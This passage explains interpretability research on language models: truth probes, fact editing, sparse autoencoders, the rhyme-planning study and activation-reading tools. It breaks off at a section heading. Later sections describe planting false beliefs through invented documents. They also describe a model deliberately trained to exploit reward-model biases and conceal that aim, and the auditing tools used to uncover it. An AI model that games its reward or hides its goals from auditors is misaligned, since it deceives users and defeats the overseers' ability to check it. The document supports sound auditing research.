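|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks both right answers highest but gives neither a probability above one half. Full knowledge in this sense means picking the right answer out of a list, which is easier than judging an answer on its own.

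The probe had the highest average K for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average gap between it and the best external score was 57 per cent for Gemma but 14 per cent for Llama. The best external score was always the "approve" one. So a model will confirm some correct answers that it fails to produce, if someone proposes them and asks whether they are right.

For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For some of these, the probe still ranked the right answer first once the researchers had added it. Those for which the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1 per cent made up 7.2 per cent of all questions.

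This limits how much a probe can improve a model's answers. The models' default answers were right 21.2 per cent of the time, and choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7 per cent. The figure would have been 32.0 per cent if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

The study used one wording per question and fairly small models. It also did not check related facts, such as whether a model that ranks Paris first as the capital of France also places Paris in France.

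### Does the probe do the work?

Gekhman and colleagues tried to keep their probe from learning the task itself instead of reading an answer that the model had computed. They used a linear probe and kept the facts in its training questions separate from those in the test. They trained it only on questions that the model usually answered correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong one. Otherwise the probe might have learned to detect whether the model was familiar with the subject, which doesn't help to choose between two answers to the same question.

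A probe for parts of speech could learn that "walk" is a verb by memorising the word, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) offers a direct test for such memorisation, called a control task. Researchers give each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, relabel the whole text accordingly and train the same kind of probe again. The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can only succeed by memorising them. The probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task is called its selectivity.

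To test a probe that judges answers about who founded a company, researchers could randomly assign "right" or "wrong" to each person's name and give that label to every answer containing the name. A probe with 90 per cent accuracy on the real labels and 85 per cent on the random ones would have a selectivity of only 5 points, so its accuracy on the real labels would be weak evidence of what the model has learned. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

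Control tasks also have flaws. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in a control task, which makes the task unlike language and rewards memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe reached 74.5 per cent on a control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task. By this measure it was the least selective probe, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The activations usually reveal which word is present, and a probe that can identify the word can memorise its random label. A high control score is therefore a reason for further tests, but it doesn't prove that the probe's result on the real task is meaningless.

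Researchers now design controls for the specific cues they suspect a probe may be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. To test for this, one control shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

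### Searching for truth without labels

Training a probe like Gekhman's requires questions whose answers people already know. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, a method meant to work without known answers. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

They write each question in two versions, such as "Did Ingvar Kamprad found IKEA? Yes" and the same question with "No". They record the activations for both, and subtract the average for all "yes" versions or all "no" versions so that the last word alone gives nothing away. Then they train a probe *p*, which outputs a number between 0 and 1, to minimise

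[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is small when the two outputs add up to about 1. The second term keeps the probe from outputting ½ for every input. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05.

Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than asking the model directly. It also stayed accurate when misleading prompts made a model answer wrongly. Someone still has to decide which end of the probe's scale means "true", because a probe that gets every answer wrong has the same loss as one that gets every answer right.

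A more serious weakness is that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the formula, as *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves. Suppose half the questions contain the word "banana" and the other half contain "shed". A probe could output 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" on every banana question, and the reverse on every shed question. Its loss would be (1 − 1)² + 0² = 0 on every question, even though its outputs would not depend on whether Kamprad founded IKEA.

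In experiments, too, adding such words at random often made the probes sort the questions by word. When film reviews included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes tended to detect her opinion of a review instead of whether the review was favourable. The method finds a prominent property that behaves consistently, which may not be truth.

### Finding a fact in the weights

Probes read activations, but the fact itself must depend on the weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find where. (Bau is the researcher whom Mounk interviewed.) Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

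1. Run it on "The founder of IKEA is" and record every activation.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the representation of "IKEA", so that it no longer gives the right name.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one recorded activation.

If the model gives the right name again, the restored activation carries information needed for the answer. Restoring activations had a strong effect in the neuron layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject.

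They then treated a weight matrix *W* in such a layer as a lookup table. A vector *k*, the key, represents the subject, and the product Wk is a value that leads to the answer. To replace the value for IKEA with a new one, *v*, they change the matrix to

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by *k* gives exactly *v*.

*C* limits the side effects of an edit. Suppose IKEA's key is (1, 0) and another company's key is (0.6, 0.8). Without *C*, the other company's value would shift by 60 per cent of the change to IKEA's. If we calculate *C* from these two keys, C⁻¹k points along (0.8, −0.6). This is at right angles to the second key, so the other company's value doesn't change. But a model may hold facts about far more subjects than a layer has dimensions, and then no edit can be at right angles to every other key.

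The edits often worked, which seemed to confirm that the team had found where the model stores facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by editing facts at various layers and comparing each edit's success with the causal tracing results. Those results were almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit, and edits could succeed in layers where tracing showed no sign of the fact.

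The two findings are compatible. Tracing identifies a place that the information passes through, while an edit only has to override the information somewhere along the way. In the loan network, the bank could approve Ana by lowering the threshold in the last step from 20 to 10, without changing the weights that compute the margin. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made.

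### Planting a false fact

An edit may also be shallow. After an edit that replaces IKEA's founder, the model may name the new person but still call Kamprad the founder when it describes his life. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply different methods implant false facts. They planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, including the claim that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then tested whether the model used each claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven in the cake example, and whether it kept the claim when challenged.

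One of the methods was AlphaEdit, a more recent technique for editing weights directly. It often changed one aspect of a fact but did not make the model's answers coherent. The test was demanding because each planted fact came with several paragraphs of background, which the researchers had to split into many one-sentence edits.

Ordinary further training worked much better. It used 40,000 invented documents written as if the claim were true, mixed with as many normal web pages. The model usually applied the claim and defended it in debate. In a second model, up to about 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning did not consistently weaken the planted claims. This method doesn't require anyone to know where the model stores a fact, but it was less reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge. After training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model used the law in physics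 problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

The team also trained a probe on 200 general-knowledge questions to tell true statements from false ones. After the model was trained on the invented documents, the probe usually classified the planted claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most outlandish claims. So a truth probe can at best detect what the model treats as true.

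A stricter probe, trained on other planted facts as well as ordinary ones, could pick out most planted falsehoods, though not the most plausible ones. Its success doesn't prove that the model "disbelieved" them. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than usual, and the researchers found, using a sparse autoencoder, that one such probe relied partly on how normal a statement seemed.

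### When nobody can check the answer

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how to get a true report from a model when nobody can check the report.

Suppose a model has processed thousands of company filings, and its activations indicate that the registered founder of a shell company is a front for someone else. No person has noticed this. To get at the information, researchers train a "reporter", a small network that answers questions using the model's activations. They train it on companies whose founders people have reliably established. Two quite different reporters would do perfectly on those examples:

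- one reports what the model's activations indicate;
- the other works out what a careful person would conclude from the available documents, and reports that.

Both would answer "Ingvar Kamprad" for IKEA, but the second would name the front for the shell company. The training examples give no reason to prefer the first, and adding more examples doesn't help if people can check all of them.

Gekhman's probe generalised to new facts, but people knew those answers too, so the result cannot show how a probe would behave on questions whose answers people can't check. Contrast-consistent search needs no human answers, but a person's opinions can be as consistent as the truth, which is why a probe could pick out Alice's opinions instead. Tools that describe activations in words have the same problem, because someone has to judge whether the descriptions are right.

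Even the first reporter would repeat the model's mistakes. If the model had learned the wrong founder for the shell company from the filings, as it learned false claims about cakes from the invented documents, an accurate report of what it learned would still name the wrong founder.

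## A rhyming couplet and the features inside a language model

A language model writes one token at a time, so it could improvise most of a line and look for a rhyming word only at the end. It could also choose the rhyming word first and write a line that leads up to it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model built by their employer, Anthropic, to find out which it does. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

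Either method could have produced this line. The team expected the model to improvise, but they found signs of "rabbit" in its activations before it had written any of the second line. To see these signs, the team needed internal units with recognisable meanings, which most researchers had given up looking for among single neurons.

### Why one neuron can respond to unrelated things

In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread divides this into two hypotheses: that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of activations, and that they fit in extra concepts by letting the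 directions overlap.

Suppose a network has two neurons and three concepts, with these directions:

- rabbits: (1, 0)
- tax: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Norway: (−0.5, −0.87)

We can read off a concept by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the concept's direction, adding the results and replacing a negative total with 0. A text about rabbits alone gives activations of (1, 0), so the result is 1 for rabbits and 0 for the other two concepts. Each of the others can be read just as easily when it occurs alone, even though the first neuron reacts to all three.

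A text about both rabbits and tax gives (0.5, 0.87), which reads as 0.5 for each concept, as if each were half present. If all three concepts occur together, they cancel out, and the result is the same as for a text about none of them. Superposition therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, a distinction made in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. For example, two concepts with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) fit into two neurons without interfering, yet the first neuron responds equally to both.

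### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions without being told what they stand for. It rewrites a list of activations *h* as a sum of learned features:

h ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ, where fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · h + cᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, with length one, and fᵢ is how active the feature is on this input. Training adjusts *b* and every dᵢ, wᵢ and cᵢ to minimise the average over a large collection of text of

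‖h − b − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, which pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each *h* from few features, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some later versions, called TopK, drop the second term and instead allow only a fixed number of features to be active at once.

In the example, let each wᵢ equal dᵢ and set *b* and every cᵢ to 0. The text about rabbits gives feature activities of 1, 0 and 0, a perfect reconstruction and a loss of λ. The text about rabbits and tax gives feature activities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, a reconstruction half the size of the original activations and a loss of 0.25 + λ.

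*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer language model. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while many of the learned features had a recognisable theme. A person or another language model suggests a name for each feature after reading the texts that activate it, so every name is a hypothesis.

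### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder lists the features present at one point in a model, but not how one feature leads to another. A transcoder gets closer to this because it imitates a computation. It takes the input *x* of a layer of neurons and learns to predict the layer's output as a sum of features, by minimising

‖layer(x) − b − Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running list of activations called the residual stream, which later layers read. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. Each feature reads from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the transcoder's imitation of every later layer's output.

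Replacing all the neurons with transcoder features gives a more readable model, but not a very accurate copy. In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report that the best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. So for each prompt, they add an error term to each layer, equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong there, and hold the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) at the values the original model used. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt.

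With these values fixed, the input to any feature *t* is a plain sum:

input to *t* = Σ aₛ wₛₜ + error terms + a constant

where aₛ is the activation of an earlier feature or token *s*, and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to *t*. In an invented case, a feature that makes the model say "rabbit" might receive 3 × 2 = 6 from a feature for rabbits, 2 × 1 = 2 from one for words that rhyme with "it", and 1 from an error term. Two-thirds of its input then comes from the rabbit feature, and one-ninth is unexplained.

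An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows running from the prompt, through the features, to the output. A full graph is too large to read, so the researchers remove the weakest parts. According to Ameisen and colleagues, the smaller graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains about 20 per cent less of the behaviour.

An attribution graph is a local explanation in terms of the features inside the model. Shapley values divide one output among the inputs, while an attribution graph divides it among the intermediate steps. Both apply only to the prompt they were computed for. A different prompt activates different features and produces different attention patterns and reconstruction errors.

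### Evidence that the rhyme came first

In the graph for the couplet, features for the sound of "it" were active at the line break after "grab it". They fed into features for "rabbit" and "habit", which both rhyme with "grab it". The "rabbit" features contributed to the last word of the next line and to the earlier choice of "like", which sets up the comparison with a starving rabbit. So at the line break "rabbit" was the stronger of the two candidates, but not quite a final choice.

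The team then changed the activations of the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line ending in "freeing it from the garden's green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes. In a sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word about 70 per cent of the time. The same intervention at other positions had little effect on the rhyme.

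These results are hard to explain if the model was improvising. If the feature had only made "habit" more likely as the last word, "His hunger was like a" would have stayed the same, but the whole line changed to suit the new ending. By contrast, AlphaZero's concept vectors helped to select good puzzles, but no one showed that the program used them to choose the moves in those puzzles.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined, so the evidence does not show that Haiku always plans its rhymes. In the other poems, the model may have improvised, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features. Emmanuel Ameisen, in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, says more generally that models often predict several tokens ahead. Anthropic has since repeated the couplet experiment with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations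 in sentences.

### From one prompt to all prompts

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are therefore successes, and even their graphs capture only part of the mechanism. The error terms have no interpretation. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, the graph can show information moving from the line break to the end of the line, but not why the model attended to the line break.

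Researchers can look for connections that don't depend on the prompt. If feature *s* writes to the residual stream in one direction and feature *t* reads from it in another, the product of the two directions gives the connection a fixed strength, V. But millions of features share a few thousand dimensions, so many pairs overlap by accident. A strong connection between two features that are never active together has no effect.

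Ameisen and colleagues therefore weight each connection by how active *s* tends to be when *t* is active:

V′ = V × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

where E is an average over a large collection of text. Suppose V is 5 for a pair that never occurs together. V′ is then 0. If V is 0.5 for another pair, and *s* has an activation of 2 in half the cases where *t* is active (and *t* is always equally strong), V′ is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The weaker connection is the one that matters. The method gave sensible results for the features Haiku uses in addition, such as those that combine a last digit of 6 with a last digit of 9.

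These averages cover only the chosen texts, so a connection that matters only in unusual prompts could be missing from the map. They also leave out effects that pass through attention, which the couplet depended on.

### Features from random and repeated training

All of this assumes that learned features reflect what the model knows, but they could also reflect patterns in the text or accidents in training the dictionary. One experiment trained sparse autoencoders on open Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, after replacing the models' trained weights with random ones. In many settings, features from the random and the trained models received similar automated ratings for how well they could be explained. Some heat maps likewise hardly change when a network's weights are randomised.

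Features with a clear theme also appear in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, so such features are poor evidence of stored knowledge. The researchers suggest that the text itself may already have the structure of superposition, which a random network would largely preserve. But they also found that features from trained models could be more abstract, while features from random networks tended to respond to particular tokens, and they accept that some features clearly come from learned computation. The "rabbit" feature in the couplet is a good candidate, because it was active before the word had appeared in the text and changing it changed the line.

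Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, repeated the training with the same model and text, changing only the random starting values. For dictionaries of 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs. They conclude that such a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

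Some of this instability depends on the design. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained with the penalty λ Σ fᵢ were more consistent than TopK ones. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply that even TopK dictionaries can agree well with suitable design choices. They report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features, where 1 means identical. Even a higher similarity would not prove that the features are the model's own, since two runs could share the same bias.

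*the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions a more basic assumption, that a large enough catalogue of features would describe a model completely. A small experiment in *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) illustrates the gap between a catalogue of features and a complete description. It tested GPT-2 small on sentences of the form "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Fifteen features of a sparse autoencoder each responded strongly to one name. Together they accounted for 31 per cent of the variance in the activations, while the autoencoder's whole dictionary of features accounted for 99.7 per cent. When all fifteen were removed at once, the model still got 98 per cent of the sentences right.

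Removing one of those features lowered the right name's lead by about 0.7 from an average of 3.7, so they had some influence. But the more selective a feature was, the less it tended to affect the answer (a correlation of −0.56). Someone who chose features by how neatly they matched a name would have chosen the wrong ones to explain the model's behaviour.

### Comparisons with probes and prompting

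If learned features capture a model's concepts, they should be good for detecting and controlling those concepts. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AxBench* on two Gemma 2 models. The simplest alternative for detecting a concept takes the average activations for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the difference as a concept vector. This method had an average AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. Asking for a concept in the prompt was the best way to make a model write about it, scoring 0.89 out of 2, compared with 0.17 for sparse autoencoders.

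In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes on learned features using 113 datasets. They focused on conditions in which a dictionary trained on huge amounts of text might be expected to help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. These probes did better than ordinary probes on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary ones gave no consistent improvement. Learned features also exposed spurious cues and badly labelled data, but simple methods exposed them too.

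Steering worked poorly partly because the wrong features were chosen. A feature that responds to texts about rabbits does not necessarily make the model write about them. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) kept only features with a clear effect on the output. Steering then worked two to three times better, nearly as well as methods trained on labelled examples.

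Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) give a different reply in the title of their paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Ones*. Both sets of comparisons begin with a concept that someone has already named and can collect examples of, whereas nobody had to suspect "habit" to find it on Haiku's shortlist. This reply seems right as far as it goes, but it makes discovery the main case for learned features, and in 2026 rival methods appeared for discovery too.

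### The dispute over single neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped to describe the cat-and-car neuron and now works at the startup Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the neuron. He now thinks it detects a V shape shared by cats' faces and the fronts of cars. It also responds to foxes' faces and the corners of pool tables, and round shapes suppress it. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he later revised the essay to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

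Cammarata attributes most other odd mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and acquires related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

His best evidence against superposition comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. When he retrained it with modern changes to the architecture, but the same data and size, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were. If a shortage of neurons had caused the problem, it should have persisted in a model of the same size. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the smaller ones learned broader concepts (one neuron for many kinds of car) rather than more jumbled ones.

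The evidence for language models is more preliminary. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron with an unrelated job for each sign would count as two poles with one main job each. He warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included.

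News reports compare the 90 per cent with the 1.7 per cent of neurons that Cammarata's own project at OpenAI had been able to interpret in 2023. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, objects that the comparison is not like for like, because the 2023 figure was for GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons in that same model. That is still a very large increase, though the standard for "one main meaning" has changed along with the tools.

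In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published Goodfire's technical results on another Qwen model:

- Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent.
- Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the rest.
- Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy which passages would activate it and which were random text.
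- Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing a neuron, in the range where it is strongly active.

A small rise in loss can matter a lot. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a rise in loss of about 5 per cent was equivalent to losing almost three-quarters of the training. Random text is also an easy comparison, and passages chosen to resemble the real ones would be a harder test of the descriptions. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and their results are best for strong activations.

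Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. They describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for John the evangelist. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure does not measure how often a neuron adds one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another.

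Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition and now heads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He also doubts that readable neurons would give a complete picture, because a neuron for pointed objects could combine with one for socks as part of a plan to take over the world.

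Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). This can be true even if 90 per cent of neurons have a good label, because those workings consist mostly of how neurons combine. In the couplet, for example, a label for every neuron active at the line break would not have explained why the next line contained "like".

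testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that one purpose of the field is to anticipate what models do in situations nobody has seen. Descriptions based on ordinary text may be least reliable there.

Readable neurons would not rule out superposition in the residual stream either. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which all write to a stream of 1,600 numbers. Three neurons could each have only one meaning and still write in the three overlapping directions for rabbits, tax and Norway. Cammarata's argument therefore supports studying neurons directly more strongly than it supports the claim that concepts never overlap in networks.

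### Methods without a trained dictionary

Neurons are already part of the model, so using them requires no dictionary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods.

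Another option is to keep the activations themselves and search them. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, suspect that a sparse autoencoder is in effect a compressed database of its training text, with some of the contents lost. Their method, HARP, keeps the database whole. It stores 26 million activations from Gemma 2 9B, each with the text around it, and a language model investigates a new activation vector *a* as follows:

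1. Find the stored activations most similar to *a* and read their texts.
2. Guess a common theme, such as music.
3. Average the activations that fit the theme to get a concept vector *u* of length one.
4. Subtract the theme, leaving a′ = a − (u · a)u.
5. Search again with a′. Accept the theme if it has disappeared from the results, then look for the next one.

If *a* is (4, 3) and *u* is (1, 0), step 4 leaves (0, 3), and the next search finds whatever the second number stands for.

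On averaged activations from Wikipedia passages and summaries of bills in Congress, HARP's lists covered 1.9 times as much of the main content as a sparse autoencoder's and 1.6 times as much as those of an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. At steering the model towards a given concept, HARP scored about ten times as high as the sparse autoencoder. The concepts came from AxBench and were labels of learned features, which should have favoured the autoencoder.

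Other language models did the scoring, and the researchers used an existing general-purpose autoencoder rather than training one for these texts. HARP also depends on the contents of its database. It did badly on the bills until the researchers added some legal documents, which took far less work than retraining a dictionary, though someone had to notice the gap. HARP examines one vector at a time, so at the line break it might well find "rabbit", but it would not trace how "rabbit" led to "like".

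## A language model with a concealed aim

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue an aim and conceal it, then had auditors try to discover the aim. The exercise has become a common test for tools that read activations, including two new kinds that describe them in ordinary sentences.

### The model and its auditors

Developers train many language models with the help of a reward model, a second model that scores responses. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, so if the reward model has a bias, the language model can learn to exploit it at the user's expense. Marks's team deliberately produced a model that does this. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the two stages:

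1. The team trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate, and another was an aversion to advising people to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

The biases left out of the second stage can be used to test whether the model has learned a general aim of pleasing reward models or just 47 separate habits, since a model that acts on these biases too has learned the general aim. One of them, according to *Diff Mining* (2026), was that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour word. Anthropic later built an open copy of the model from Llama 3.3 70B. The copy pursued the aim in situations unlike its training and did not reveal it under automated questioning.

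Four human teams investigated the original model. To succeed, an auditor had to find the aim behind the odd habits. In a review of the exercise, Denamganaï (2026, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*) notes that interpretability tools helped, but that searching the training data by meaning was a strong alternative. Later in 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* showed that AI agents can also uncover a hidden goal. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, those agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text left out the invented documents. The sparse autoencoder may therefore have been mainly an elaborate way to search for those documents.

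That would be of little use if the incriminating documents were extremely rare or absent, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) considers possible for real models. A harder test is to find the aim without access to the training data.

### Asking questions about activations

*LatentQA* proposed training a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained such models on more varied tasks and called them activation oracles.

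An oracle is a copy of the model under study with some extra training. Its prompt contains a question and a few placeholder tokens. At an early layer, the researchers take the activation *v* that they want to understand, scale it to the length of the oracle's own activation *h* at a placeholder, and add the two:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Suppose *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (0, 10). The length of *h* is 5 and the direction of *v* is (0, 1), so h′ is (3, 9). The oracle then answers the question in the usual way.

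The training set had about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about a model's instructions, such as what tone they told it to adopt;
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is favourable;
- requests to predict the words just before or after the activations.

None of the activations came from models trained to conceal information. Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracle on 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about one secret word, such as "moon", without ever stating it. The oracle identified the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability tool. The word was not in the text, so the oracle could not identify it just by recovering the model's input.

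In another test, the researchers taught models the tastes and origins of 100 invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. The oracle correctly answered about 14 per cent of questions about the person for three open models and 35 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The open models themselves correctly answered over 80 per cent of such questions when asked directly, so the oracle recovered only a small part of what they had stored.

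The simple method of starting a message with words like "The secret is" and letting the model finish it was also competitive at extracting secrets. Text-only methods did better than the oracle on one of three kinds of secret.

Oracles also depend on the auditor asking the right question. An auditor who doesn't suspect that a model treats its user as Russian would not think to ask about it, and an oracle that is asked may answer "yes" only because the question suggests it.

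### Turning an activation into text and back

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, needs no question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes an activation *h* and writes a description *z*, and the reconstructor reads *z* and tries to rebuild *h*. Training minimises the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The researchers first scale every activation to length one. They measure success by the share of variance recovered:

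1 − (average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each is a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9), each squared error is 0.1, and the share recovered is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8.

Training goes as follows:

1. Cut many texts off at random points and record the activation at each cut. Have another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarise what in the text up to that point would help to predict the next words.
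2. Train the verbaliser to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. The pair now recovers 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.
3. Take new activations and have the verbaliser describe them.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to bring its outputs closer to the original activations.
5. Use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser favour descriptions that led to small errors, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.
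6. Repeat steps 3 to 5. The finished NLAs recover 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance.

The loss does not require a description to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalisers ended up writing garbled text while the reconstructions improved. The finished NLAs do not seem to rely on a private code, because paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

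### A rabbit, a mouse and some replies in Russian

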